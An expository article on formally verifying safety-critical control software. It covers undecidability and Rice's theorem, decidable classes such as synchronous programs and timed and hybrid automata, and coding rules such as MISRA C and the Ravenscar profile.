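# Sound but incomplete verification of safety-critical control software, and its extension to neural controllers

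## Control software and what undecidability rules out

Program verification means proving that a program has some property in every run it could ever make. A test checks only a single run, and the control program of an aircraft can make far more different runs than anyone could try. Engineers have therefore turned to proof for programs whose failure could kill people, with some success. In November 2003, the program analyser Astrée proved a whole class of errors absent from the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. A well-known theorem limits automatic proof but still allows proofs like this one. It also doesn't support the claim, made by some writers, that nobody can verify a learned system such as a neural network.

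### The control loop and its errors

A control program reads measurements from sensors, works out what the machine should do next, and sends commands to actuators, the motors and valves and hydraulic jacks that move things. It does this over and over at a fixed rate. In outline:

```
set the state to its starting values
repeat for ever:
    read the sensors
    compute the commands and the new state
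    send the commands to the actuators
    wait for the next clock tick
```

The state is whatever the program carries over from one pass to the next, such as a running average of a noisy signal. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) give essentially this outline for the programs they analysed. They report that the style of design behind it is used in systems ranging from letter-sorting machines to nuclear safety systems and fly-by-wire aircraft. Engineers often draw the control law as a block diagram and let a code generator write the program. *Incremental Bounded Model Checking for Embedded Software (extended version)* (2014) describes generated code of this kind as having only one loop that runs without limit, the outer one. Any loop inside it, such as one that steps through an array, has a maximum number of passes fixed in advance.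 Signals can also have different rates. The flight-control example in *Implementing Multi-Periodic Critical Systems* (2010) has three inputs that arrive every 10 time units, a fourth that arrives every 120, and an output every 40.

The control loop may run for a long time. In *Varieties of Static Analyzers*, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues analyse small control programs on the assumption that they run for ten hours, or 3,600,000 clock ticks, with one pass through the loop every hundredth of a second. One of their examples counts the ticks for which an input has stayed on. Over ten hours the counter cannot exceed 3,600,001. With no limit on the running time, it could reach 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, after about 248 days, which is longer than most test campaigns last, and the next increment would overflow.

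That overflow is a runtime error, an operation with no defined result. Dividing by zero and reading or writing outside the bounds of an array are also runtime errors. The program's behaviour after such an error is unpredictable. When Cousot and colleagues ran a tiny C program that reads far outside an array, it printed a different number on each of three machines and crashed on a fourth. On a desktop computer, a runtime error usually leads to an error message and a lost window, but in an aircraft, the program that stops or continues with meaningless values may be moving the control surfaces.

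Runtime errors are also attractive targets for proof because nobody has to write a costly specification, meaning a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Blanchet and colleagues point out that a tool can extract the conditions to check from the source code itself, such as that a divisor is not zero or that an index is in range. The guarantee is modest, since a program free of runtime errors can still control an aircraft incorrectly and crash it.

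### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

No tool can take an arbitrary program and always report correctly whether it can ever divide by zero. This follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program stops on a given input. A question about programs is undecidable when no single algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program. The undecidability of halting goes back to a paper that Alan Turing published in 1937. The usual argument supposes that a procedure `halts(p, w)` always reports correctly whether program p stops on input w. One could then write a program g that takes the text of a program p, calls `halts(p, p)`, and does the opposite: it loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When g runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever `halts(g, g)` reports, so no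 such procedure can exist.

The difficulty arises even in short programs that are not contrived. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) gives a loop of a few lines that takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Lothar Collatz conjectured in 1937 that this loop stops for every starting number. By 2020, people had checked every starting number up to 2^68, but nobody had proved the conjecture.

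In 1953 Henry Rice extended undecidability from halting to nearly every question about what a program does. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato's *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* states the result for programs as the undecidability of every nontrivial semantic property. A semantic property, such as "never outputs a number above 100", depends on what the program does when run, whereas "has fewer than 500 lines" depends only on its text. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't.

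Division by zero needs only a special case, which has a direct proof. Suppose a detector D accepts the text of any program and always answers, correctly, whether some run of that program divides by zero. Pick any machine M and any input w, and write this program:

```
run M on input w
x = 1 / 0
```

"Run M" means simulating M step by step from its table of instructions. The simulation uses lookups and comparisons but no division, so the program's only division is in the last line. Execution reaches that line exactly when M halts on w, so the program divides by zero if and only if M halts on w. We could therefore use D to decide whether any M halts on any w, just by writing out the two-line program and without running M. No algorithm can decide this for every M and w, so D does not exist.

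No detector can succeed even if it is given only programs that stop. Møller and Schwartzbach prove this with a self-referential argument like the one about g, but a small change to the two-line program also proves it. The changed program reads a whole number n, runs M on w for at most n steps, and divides by zero only if M has stopped by then. This program stops on every input, and some value of n makes it divide by zero if and only if M halts on w.

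Safety can be undecidable even when each pass through the control loop is short. A program can carry out one step of M on each pass, store M's working memory in its state, and divide by zero on the pass in which M stops. Deciding whether the program ever divides by zero is then as hard as deciding whether M ever stops. The only thing this construction needs that a flight computer lacks is unlimited memory.

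### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that accepts every program, always returns an answer, and is always right. It does not rule out correct answers for particular programs. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer writing in Communications of the ACM, illustrates this with two toy loops, one that stops at once and one that plainly never does. An analyser that classifies both correctly is easy to write, and he adds that working tools now give sound answers about termination for very large classes of programs.

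A tool builder can therefore choose which of several things to give up. One is generality. If the tool may refuse programs outside some restricted class, Rice's theorem no longer applies. The class must be chosen with care, though, because even a program without loops can be hard to verify. Møller and Schwartzbach mention the equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. If a program computes 1 / (x³ + y³ + z³ − 42) for integer inputs of any size, checking whether it can divide by zero means determining whether the equation has an integer solution. That was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when more than a million hours of computing produced an answer.

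A verifier can also give up the requirement of a definite answer every time and return "unknown" when it fails to find a proof. Less conveniently, it may sometimes never return. Cousot and colleagues describe a loop that adds one to x and y on each pass, both starting from zero, and then checks that x equals y. The verifier SLAM works through the candidate counterexamples x = 1, y = 0, then x = 2, y = 1, and so on, without ever deriving the general relation that would rule them all out.

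A tool builder can also give up full automation and let a person supply part of the proof. To prove termination, the person typically supplies a loop variant, a whole-number quantity that decreases on every pass and never goes below zero. Finding a variant may take insight, but the tool only has to check it, which is usually much easier.

The remaining option is to give up soundness, which means that a tool may report "no errors found" when errors exist. Many commercial bug finders work this way.

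### Sound, complete, alarm, false alarm

These trades need exact names. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato define a verifier as a procedure that takes a program P and a property a, always finishes, and returns either "true" or "don't know"; "proved" and "unknown" will serve here. Then:

- a verifier is **sound** if, whenever it returns "proved", P really has the property a;
- a verifier is **complete** if, whenever P has the property a, it returns "proved".

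Rice's theorem implies that no verifier for a nontrivial semantic property is both sound and complete. Either is easy to achieve alone. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound because it never makes a false claim, but it is useless. One that always returns "proved" is complete but worse than useless. *Of compiler warnings discussions* (Cuoq, 2013) gives the practical equivalent of the first for C, a tool that warns at every pointer dereference and array access. It misses no out-of-bounds access, but it gives too many warnings to be useful. Soundness is therefore a minimum requirement, and the engineering task is to return "proved" as often as possible while remaining sound.

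An analyser for runtime errors reports "unknown" as an alarm at each point in the program that it cannot prove safe. The alarm is false if no real execution goes wrong there. Cousot and colleagues give an example program that computes 1/x only if two integers satisfy 7y² − 1 = x². Astrée raises an alarm at the division because it only bounds x between −32766 and 32766, a range that includes zero. The alarm is false because the division never runs. A perfect square leaves remainder 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, while 7y² − 1 leaves 6. A sound analyser can therefore raise an alarm where there is no error, but if it raises none, the program has no errors of the kind it checks for.

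Some writers on bug-finding tools swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". In the coding guidelines of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a "complete" tool finds every violation and a "sound" tool raises no false alarms. Møller and Schwartzbach note the same usage in automated testing, where a sound tool is one whose reported errors are all genuine. The confusion arises partly because the terms depend on what a tool is meant to guarantee. Meyer gives the example of a tool that wrongly classifies reachable code as unreachable. In a style checker, this mistake produces a false alarm, so the tool is incomplete. In a compiler that deletes unreachable code, the same mistake breaks the program, so the tool is unsound. Verification is meant to guarantee the absence of errors, which determines the usage above.

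Some analysis tools are deliberately unsound because soundness can make their results much less precise. Cousot and colleagues illustrate this with one line of C, `*p = 42`, which stores 42 wherever the pointer p points. Suppose the analyser has worked out only that p points to one of 1,000 variables. To stay sound, it must assume that any of them may now hold 42. If it had previously shown that 900 of them lay between 0 and 1, it loses that information and raises false alarms throughout the rest of the program. An unsound tool can ignore the assignment and keep the earlier bounds. In a manifesto on such practices in Communications of the ACM, a group of researchers wrote that they knew of no sound whole-program analyser that could handle industrial-strength programs in a mainstream language, and that most users can live without one. Astrée is only a partial counterexample, because it accepts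 only C without recursion or dynamic memory allocation. It therefore gives up generality as well as completeness, but the loss of generality matters little for control programs, which are written in a style that avoids those features.

### The objection that computers are finite

The proofs above all concern machines with unlimited memory, which do not exist. Cuoq, a developer of the Frama-C analyser, objects for this reason to the way people invoke the halting problem. A real computer has a finite number of states, which he puts at 256^(10^9) for a billion bytes of storage. The question about division by zero is therefore decidable for a real computer. One procedure starts from the initial state, follows every possible sensor reading, and records each new state until no more appear. Because the number of states is finite, the procedure must end, and its answer is exact.

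The objection is correct, and the procedure is hopeless. A single 32-bit variable has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible values, and a computer that checked a billion states a second would get through them in just over four seconds. Two such variables have 2^64 combinations, and the same computer would need 585 years. A program with a hundred 32-bit variables has 3,200 bits of state, hence

2^3200 ≈ 2 × 10^963 states.

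Checking every combination of values for a hundred variables, at a billion combinations a second, would take about 2 × 10^954 seconds. Only about 4 × 10^17 seconds have passed since the Big Bang. A computer a trillion times as fast would still need about 2 × 10^942 seconds. Some combinations may be unreachable, but nobody can assume that the reachable ones are few. A program with a hundred variables is also small. In the family of programs that Blanchet and colleagues studied, the number of variables grows roughly in proportion to the length of the code, which runs to 132,000 lines.

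Cuoq grants that a sound and complete analyser is hard to build even for real computers, which have finite memory. He bases most of his optimism on the fact that people only want to analyse the programs people write, which seems the right basis for it. Finite memory removes the logical impossibility but leaves a practical one, because a tool can't check every state individually in a reasonable time. It must describe many states at once, with statements such as "x lies between 0 and 100". When such a statement covers states the program can't reach, some of them will sometimes be bad, and a sound verifier must then answer "unknown" even though the machine is finite.

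## Languages small enough for an algorithm to decide

A tool that describes many states at once doesn't have to lose precision, provided the programs it accepts are simple enough. For some restricted classes of program the description stays exact, and an algorithm can give a correct, definite answer every time. A **decidable sublanguage** consists of:

- a class of programs or models;
- a class of properties;
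- an algorithm that takes any program and any property from these classes, always stops, and correctly reports whether the program has the property.

Such an algorithm is both sound and complete for the classes of programs and properties it covers. Decidability depends on both the programs and the properties, because an algorithm may exist for one question about a class of programs but not for another. Some language restrictions, such as MISRA C (a set of coding rules for C) and SPARK (a subset of Ada), make programs easier to verify but come with no such algorithm.

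An algorithm can decide the class of all programs on real computers only in principle, because these programs have too many states to check. In the useful classes, either the programs have few enough states to search, or an algorithm can sort their infinitely many states into a finite number of groups.

### Code without loops

Code without loops has finitely many paths, and a tool can turn each path into a formula. In this fragment, x is an integer input:

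```
if x > 0 then y = 2*x + 2
         else y = 3 - x
z = 10 / y
```

If x is positive, the division fails only when 2x + 2 = 0, which would make x = −1. Otherwise it fails only when 3 − x = 0, which would make x = 3. Both cases are contradictions, so the fragment never divides by zero. Any path that only adds, subtracts, compares and multiplies by constants gives a system of linear equations and inequalities, and known algorithms decide whether such a system has a solution. The running time depends mainly on the number of paths. Thirty `if` statements in a row give 2^30 paths, about a billion. Modern solvers rarely need to examine them one by one, but nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time in the worst case.

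This proof is correct for the linear model, which treats x as a mathematical integer, but wrong for the program on a machine whose 32-bit arithmetic wraps round. There, x = 2,147,483,647 makes 2x + 2 equal to 2^32, which the machine stores as 0, and the division fails. A bit-vector solver, which represents each variable as a row of bits and each operation as a logic circuit, can find this input. The question stays decidable because there are only finitely many bit patterns.

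Statements about integers become undecidable once variables can be multiplied together, because no algorithm can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has integer solutions. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) cites Alfred Tarski's result that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison, "for all" and "there exists". The general method for eliminating "for all" and "there exists" takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, even for linear statements. Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer, so a statement about real numbers can encode an equation about integers.

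### Synchronous programs

A control program runs for ever, but a single pass through its control loop is often loop-free. *The Synchronous Data Flow Programming Language LUSTRE* (Halbwachs, Caspi and colleagues, 1991) describes a language for such programs. Every Lustre variable stands for an endless sequence with one value per pass. The expression `pre(x)` gives the value of x on the previous pass, and `a -> b` gives a on the first pass and b from then on. All the equations take effect together, as though computing took no time. Engineers justify this assumption by checking that the machine finishes each pass before the next input arrives, which is feasible because the compiled code for a pass contains no loop. A variable may depend on its own past values but not on its own current value, so the compiler can always find an order in which to compute the equations, as *The Synchronous Languages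 12 Years Later* (Benveniste, Caspi and colleagues) explains.

Verimag, the Grenoble laboratory that designed Lustre, reports on its page *The Synchronous Language Lustre* that the language moved into industry in 1993 and is now the core of SCADE, a tool that Airbus and Schneider Electric use.

If every variable is Boolean, the program has finitely many states, and an algorithm can visit them all. Halbwachs and colleagues use a watchdog as an example, a device that gives a warning if a deadline passes while it is armed. In a slightly condensed form:

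```
armed   = set -> (set or (pre(armed) and not reset))
warning = armed and deadline
```

The watchdog must never give a warning on a pass when `reset` arrives, assuming that `set` and `reset` never arrive on the same pass. The program can be in one of three states: on its first pass, previously armed, or previously unarmed. The three Boolean inputs have eight combinations, and the assumption excludes two. That leaves 3 × 6 = 18 cases, and the requirement holds in all of them. Without the assumption, the requirement fails because `set` overrides `reset` when both arrive, and a deadline on the same pass then triggers a warning.

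Each additional bit of memory can double the number of states, so a program with 40 bits can have about 10^12. Running two programs side by side multiplies their state counts. Tools often avoid enumerating every state by using k-induction, which assumes that a property held on the previous k passes and proves that it holds on the next one.

Halbwachs and colleagues extend the watchdog with an integer that counts down the passes until the deadline. If the delay is at most 1,000 passes, this counter multiplies the number of states by about a thousand, and the question remains decidable. It is still decidable with one counter of unlimited size, but not with two. A two-counter machine has a finite program and two whole-number variables, which it can only increase by one, decrease by one, and test for zero. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky proved that such a machine can simulate any computer.

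The simulation splits a Turing machine's tape at the reading head into two stacks of bits and stores each stack as a binary number in a counter. Pushing a bit doubles the number and adds the bit, while popping one halves the number, rounding down. A third counter is used for scratch work. For example, the machine doubles a number by repeatedly subtracting one from it and adding two to the scratch counter. Minsky then packed the three numbers a, b and c into one counter as 2^a · 3^b · 5^c and used a second counter for scratch work. Adding one to b multiplies the packed number by 3, and b is zero exactly when that number is not divisible by 3. Since a control loop can run one step of this simulation per pass, two unlimited counters are enough to make its safety undecidable.

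### Timed automata

Synchronous programs measure time in whole passes, but an alarm can sound or a pipe can break between passes. *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) introduced timed automata, which combine a finite set of modes with real-valued clocks that all advance at the same rate. A move from one mode to another may require clocks to satisfy conditions such as x < 2 and may reset clocks to zero.

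The clocks have infinitely many possible readings, yet Alur and Dill show that an algorithm only needs to distinguish finitely many groups, called regions. They first rescale time so that every constant in the conditions is a whole number. Two sets of readings then belong to the same region if they agree on:

- the whole-number part of each clock, except that once a clock exceeds the largest constant the model compares it with, its exact value no longer matters;
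- which of the remaining clocks read exactly a whole number;
- the order of the fractional parts of those clocks.

For example, the readings x = 0.3, y = 0.7 and x = 0.2, y = 0.9 both lie in the region 0 < x < y < 1. Every comparison with a whole number gives the same result for both, and in both cases y will reach 1 before x does. Any sequence of moves possible from one is therefore possible from the other, though the waits may differ slightly. If the model compares x with constants up to 2 and y with constants up to 1, there are 28 regions: 6 points, 14 line segments and 8 open areas. A search through modes and regions always ends and gives the exact answer. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) presents this kind of grouping, called a finite bisimulation quotient, as the usual way to establish decidability for models with continuous variables.

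For n clocks with largest constants c₁ to cₙ, the number of regions is at most

n! · 2^n · (2c₁ + 2) · … · (2cₙ + 2).

With ten clocks and constants up to 100, the bound on the number of regions is about 4 × 10^32. Reachability is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows polynomially with the size of the model, but every known algorithm can take exponential time. *Zone-based verification of timed automata* (2022) calls the region method useless in practice for this reason. Practical tools work with zones, which are larger sets of clock values defined by bounds on the clocks and on the differences between them.

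For timed automata, decidability depends on the question. Alur and Dill prove that no algorithm can determine whether a timed automaton allows every possible timed sequence of events. Their proof builds an automaton that accepts a sequence if it contains a mistake when read as a record of a two-counter machine's computation. Detecting one mistake takes only a few clocks, and the automaton accepts every sequence exactly when the computation in question doesn't exist. So no algorithm can decide whether one timed automaton allows everything another does, which is a problem for anyone who wants to write the specification as a timed automaton too. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) notes that two clocks are enough for undecidability. The question is decidable if the specification is deterministic, meaning that each sequence of events has at most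 one run.

Small changes to the conditions also affect decidability. Comparing the difference of two clocks with a constant preserves it, but conditions that add clocks together, such as x + y < z + w, make even reachability undecidable.

### A valve that must close in time

Suppose a valve must close within 5 s of an alarm from a gas sensor. The controller polls the sensor every 2 s, and the valve takes between 1 and 2 s to close after the command. In the worst case, the alarm comes just after a poll. The controller detects it 2 s later and the valve takes another 2 s to close, for a total of 4 s.

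The corresponding timed automaton has three clocks: p for the time since the last poll, a for the time since the alarm, and v for the time since the command. Its four modes are quiet, pending, closing and closed, with these moves:

- whenever p reaches 2, the controller polls and resets p;
- an alarm can move the automaton from quiet to pending at any time, and resets a;
- the next poll moves it from pending to closing, and resets v;
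- it moves from closing to closed at some point while v is between 1 and 2.

The requirement fails if a exceeds 5 before the valve has closed. The largest constants are 2, 5 and 2, so the formula gives at most 6 · 2³ · 6 · 12 · 6 = 20,736 regions, or 82,944 combinations of region and mode. A search of the reachable combinations finds no failure. If the controller polled every 4 s instead, the search would return a failing run that takes 6 s. Adding up the delays by hand is quicker for a single valve, but the automaton is more useful when several valves share a controller and the worst case depends on the order of events.

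Real clocks drift, but timed automata assume perfect ones. If the controller's clock runs at between 0.9 and 1.1 times the true rate, a poll interval can last up to 2 / 0.9 ≈ 2.22 s, and the worst case becomes about 4.22 s. The model is now a hybrid automaton, whose variables can change continuously at rates other than 1. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) identifies a class that includes this model, the initialised rectangular automata. A hybrid automaton is *rectangular* if each variable's rate lies in a fixed interval in each mode and the conditions only compare variables with constants. It is *initialised* if a variable gets a fresh value from a fixed interval every time its rate interval changes. Reachability for this class is PSPACE-complete, as it is for timed automata.

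The proof replaces each variable with two, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound. Suppose the water level in a tank starts at 30 cm and falls at between 2 and 4 cm/s. After t seconds it lies between 30 − 4t and 30 − 2t, so tracking these two bounds is enough. Each bound changes at a fixed rate, and dividing the bound by its rate turns it into an ordinary clock. When the rate changes, the divisor changes too, and a level carried over from before the change would no longer fit the finite grid of regions. The variable therefore needs a fresh value whenever its rate changes.

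That condition is hard to reconcile with physics, because a water level doesn't jump when a pump switches on. If the pump always switches on at exactly 10 cm, the model can assign the level the value 10 at that moment without losing accuracy. If the pump switches on somewhere between 10 and 12 cm, the model has to let the level jump to any value in that range, which adds behaviours the real tank doesn't have.

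### A valve that can pause

Now suppose the valve can stop partway, perhaps because hydraulic pressure drops, and later continue from the same position. On a scale from 0 (open) to 1 (closed), its position changes at a rate of 0.5 to 1 per second while it moves and 0 while it is stopped. The position keeps its value when the rate changes, so the automaton is no longer initialised. Henzinger and colleagues prove that reachability is then undecidable in general. Their proof uses only ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, a clock that the automaton can pause.

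They use these clocks to simulate a two-counter machine. A count of u becomes a clock reading of 2^(1−u), so the counts 0, 1 and 2 become 2, 1 and 1/2. To subtract one from the count, the automaton doubles the reading by running the stopwatch for as long as the reading, pausing it, and running it for the same time again. To add one, it guesses half the reading, doubles the guess, and checks that the result matches the original. No clock needs to exceed 4, even though the counts are unlimited, because larger counts become smaller readings. A count of 40 needs a reading of about 2 × 10⁻¹² time units.

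The problem is undecidable for the class as a whole, but this valve may still be easy to verify. If it can pause only once, for at most half a second, it closes within 4.5 s. A tool can also compute the reachable states step by step until it reaches a bad state or finds no new ones. HyTech, a verifier for hybrid automata, works this way, but the computation may never end.

A narrower question can restore decidability. The requirement only concerns the 5 s after an alarm, so an engineer can start the model at the alarm, with p anywhere between 0 and 2, and check only those 5 s. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that reachability within a fixed time is decidable for rectangular automata without initialisation, provided that no variable ever decreases continuously. The pausing valve meets this condition. The computation is more demanding than before. *Time-bounded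 Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) shows that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so the worst case provably takes more than polynomial time. If variables can both rise and fall, as a valve's position would if it could spring back open, the time-bounded question is undecidable too. Krishna, Manasa and Trivedi (2014), in *On The Reachability Problem for Recursive Hybrid Automata*, applied a time bound to models with recursive procedures, hoping to cover design environments such as Simulink, but found the question undecidable with five or more clocks.

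Coupling the variables can also take a model out of the decidable class. Henzinger and colleagues show that comparing variables with each other makes the problem undecidable if even one variable runs at a constant rate other than 1. Ordinary clocks can be compared because they all advance at the same rate, so the difference between two of them stays constant until a reset. *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (2013) shows that three variables are enough to make the problem undecidable, even if they move at constant rates that change only when the system enters a different region of its state space. In a real pipe, the valve's speed may depend on the pressure while the pressure depends on how far the valve has closed. Modeling this takes differential equations, which are well outside the rectangular class.

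### Answers with a numerical margin

The stopwatch proof relies on readings exact to a trillionth of a unit and beyond, and no engineer would want safety to depend on that. Gao and colleagues show that much more becomes decidable if answers may be wrong within a stated margin. Their method covers statements about real variables, each confined to a bounded range. The statements may use any function that a program can evaluate to any desired precision, which includes sine, the exponential function and the solutions of many differential equations. For a statement φ and a margin δ > 0, the algorithm returns one of two answers:

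- φ is true;
- the δ-strengthening of φ is false.

The strengthening of φ replaces each condition of the form t > 0 with the slightly stricter t > δ. For the original valve, let φ state that 5 − w − c > 0 for every waiting time w between 0 and 2 and every closing time c between 1 and 2. With δ = 0.1, the strengthening requires 5 − w − c > 0.1. The smallest possible value of 5 − w − c is 1, so the strengthening holds and the algorithm must answer that φ is true. If closing could take up to 2.95 s, the smallest value would be 0.05. φ would then be true and its strengthening false, so both answers would be correct and the algorithm could return either. If closing could take up to 3.2 s, φ would be false, and the algorithm would have to answer that the strengthening is false.

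When φ states that the system is safe, the algorithm answers "φ is true" only if the system is safe, so it is sound. Its other answer means only that the system is unsafe or within δ of being unsafe, so the algorithm can raise a false alarm only about a system whose safety margin is at most δ.

The algorithm can always finish because the functions are continuous and it can compute how finely to divide the ranges. For the valve, 40 × 20 = 800 squares with sides of 0.05 s cover all the combinations of w and c. Within a square, 5 − w − c differs from its value at the centre by at most 0.05. If every central value exceeds 0.05, then φ is true. If some central value is 0.05 or less, the strengthened statement fails at that centre. The same method works for a function with no exact formula if a program can bound how fast the function varies.

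A simple grid like this becomes too large as variables are added. Ten variables with 40 divisions each need about 10^16 cells. Gao and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete for "there exists" statements with sine and exponentials, and PSPACE-complete when differential equations and arbitrary combinations of "for all" and "there exists" appear. These problems are hard, but their exact versions are undecidable. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), Gao and colleagues' solver, dReal, also produces a proof of its answer that a separate program can check.

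The general problem becomes undecidable if either the bounded ranges or the margin is removed. When engineers write out a system's behaviour pass by pass, a single statement covers only a fixed number of passes. To prove that a control loop is safe for ever, they need something more, such as a set of safe states that contains all the starting states and that no pass can leave.

### The gap between model and program

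An exact answer about a model applies to the real system only if the model is accurate. Suppose the real controller waits for two polls in a row to confirm an alarm, a common precaution against a noisy sensor, but the model omits this rule. If the alarm starts just after a poll, the second poll comes 4 s later and the valve closes up to 6 s after the alarm. The proof that the valve closes within 4 s is still correct for the timed automaton, but the real system violates the requirement. The region search cannot reveal the omission because it checks only the automaton, not the controller's code.

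Lustre narrows this gap because engineers compile the same text that they verify. However, the exhaustive search suits only the Boolean part of a Lustre program, and control programs also calculate with measurements. One of the first examples from Halbwachs and colleagues is a filter that smooths a signal by adding constant multiples of current and remembered values. Its memory holds two real numbers, so the search has no finite list of states to visit. If the program also switches between formulas according to those numbers, it computes a piecewise-linear map, for which reachability is undecidable in general.

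## Coding rules and contracts in general-purpose languages

Engineers write most control software in C or Ada, or generate C from a block diagram or a synchronous language such as Lustre. Projects usually adopt rules that forbid some constructs of these languages. Most such rules do not make verification decidable, although many people believe they do. Even without recursion, dynamic memory, inner loops or pointers, a control loop with two unbounded integers can simulate a two-counter machine, so verification remains undecidable. The finite size of machine integers makes safety decidable in principle, with or without the rules.

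Coding rules improve the precision and efficiency of sound analysis. Cousot and colleagues write that banning recursion, dynamic memory allocation and side effects in expressions can help considerably with both.

### What each restriction buys

Gerard Holzmann, who led a software reliability laboratory at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), thought that most coding guidelines had little effect. They typically contained well over 100 rules, and tools could rarely check them thoroughly. In *The Power of 10*, Holzmann (2006) proposed ten strict rules for C that a tool can check.

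One rule bans recursion, so the call graph, which records which function calls which, has no cycles. A tool can then work out how much stack memory the program needs. Suppose `main` needs 64 bytes and calls `filter`, which needs 48, and `control`, which needs 96. If `control` also calls `limit`, which needs 16, the deepest chain takes 64 + 96 + 16 = 176 bytes. With recursion, the tool would first have to bound the depth of the calls. An analyser can also treat each call as if the function's body were pasted in at that point. If `limit` handles an altitude in one place and an angle in another, the analyser can keep the two ranges separate.

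Another rule bans dynamic memory allocation after the program has initialised. This removes errors such as using memory after freeing it, and leaves a fixed set of memory cells that the analyser can track individually. Without the ban, one line inside a loop could create any number of cells, and the analyser would have to describe them together. If they all held 0 and the program wrote 5 to one of them, the analyser could only record that each now holds 0 or 5, whereas for a single named variable it can replace 0 with 5.

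Holzmann also requires every loop to have a fixed upper bound that a tool can easily prove, except for loops meant to run forever. The Collatz loop breaks this rule, but a programmer can make it comply by adding a limit of, say, 1,000 passes and returning an error if the loop reaches it. The loop then stops whether or not the Collatz conjecture is true, though it may still be hard to determine whether any input triggers the error.

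Restricting pointers helps the analyser determine which memory cell an assignment changes, so it loses less information at lines like the earlier `*p = 42`. Holzmann allows only one level of dereferencing. He also bans function pointers, because a tool may be unable to rule out recursion if it can't determine which function a call will reach.

Holzmann's rules make the programmer responsible for resolving "unknown" results. If the tool can't prove a loop bound, the code breaks the rule. If an analyser gives a false warning, the programmer must rewrite the code until the warning disappears. The analyser remains incomplete, but the project only accepts programs on which the analyser succeeds.

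### A fixed set of tasks

Many controllers run several tasks on one processor, and each must finish before its deadline. The traditional way to make their timing analysable is to call procedures in a fixed order instead of running separate tasks. *Guide for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile* (Burns, Dobbing and Vardanega, 2017) describes this method as easy to analyse but inflexible. The Ravenscar profile, defined at a workshop in 1997, is a subset of Ada's tasking features that allows separate tasks but keeps them predictable. A program can't create tasks, abort them or change their priorities while it runs, and tasks are meant never to end.

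With a fixed set of tasks, an engineer can calculate the worst-case response time of each one. Suppose three tasks share a processor, in order of priority:

- task A needs 2 ms every 10 ms;
- task B needs 5 ms every 20 ms;
- task C needs 12 ms every 50 ms.

In the worst case, all three become ready at once. C needs 12 ms itself, but in that time A can start twice and B once, for a total of 12 + 4 + 5 = 21 ms. In 21 ms, A can start three times and B twice, for a total of 12 + 6 + 10 = 28 ms. Repeating the calculation for 28 ms gives the same total, so C always finishes within 28 ms, well before it is due to start again. If the program could create tasks as it ran, there would be no fixed list of interruptions to add up. Burns and colleagues call static timing analysis impractical in that case. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile* (2025) covers multicore processors,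 where the profile requires a fixed assignment of tasks to cores.

Even this profile requires a check at run time. It allows at most one task to wait in a queue for a given event, but a tool can't always establish this in advance, and the program raises an error if a second task joins. Burns and colleagues suggest letting only one task in the whole program make the call that joins the queue, which a tool can check from the source code. The profile doesn't restrict the code inside each task, so a Ravenscar program can still divide by zero.

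### MISRA's decidable and undecidable rules

The most widely used coding rules for C came from the car industry. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) recounts that Ford and Land Rover were each developing their own rules when the MISRA consortium began work on a common set, which it published in 1998. According to MISRA, the rail, aerospace, military and medical sectors have since adopted these rules.

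MISRA labels a rule "decidable" if an algorithm can always determine whether a program obeys it, and "undecidable" otherwise. The "decidable" label does not mean that the safety of a compliant program is decidable, though it may be one source of that common belief. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022), in *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, count 37 undecidable rules out of 158 in the 2012 edition with its second amendment. As a rule of thumb, a rule is decidable if it depends only on things known at compile time, such as types and names. It is almost certainly undecidable if it depends on the values of variables or on whether execution reaches some point.

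Rule 11.4, which advises against converting between integers and pointers to objects, is decidable. This line breaks it:

```
volatile uint32_t *timer = (volatile uint32_t *)0x40000024u;
```

A checker only has to look at the types, so a line it flags may still be correct. Programs often reach hardware registers through fixed addresses, for example, and engineers then document the exception.

Rule 12.2 is undecidable. It requires the distance of a shift to be within range, which for a 32-bit number means 0 to 31:

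```
uint32_t select_bit(uint32_t n) {
    return (uint32_t)1 << n;
}
```

This function obeys the rule only if every call that can happen passes a value of at most 31. The C standard leaves the result for n = 32 undefined. Intel processors since the 286 use only the last five bits of the shift distance, so they shift by 0 and give 1, not the 0 a programmer might expect. The rule is undecidable because replacing the division in the earlier two-line program with `select_bit(32)` gives a program that breaks the rule exactly when machine M halts.

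When a checker can't tell whether a shift is in range, it can do one of four things, according to Bagnara and colleagues:

- give no message, and so miss some violations;
- report a violation, and so raise some false alarms;
- do one in some cases and the other in the rest, and so make both kinds of mistake;
- issue a separate caution, which misses nothing and keeps possible violations apart from certain ones.

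A clean report proves compliance only if the checker reports every case it can't resolve. MathWorks' *Undecidable MISRA C:2012 Rules and Directives Supported by Polyspace Bug Finder* states that the tool shows only a subset of the possible issues for undecidable rules, so its clean report doesn't prove compliance with them. The programmer can also make a shift by `n` easy to check by testing `n < 32` just before it.

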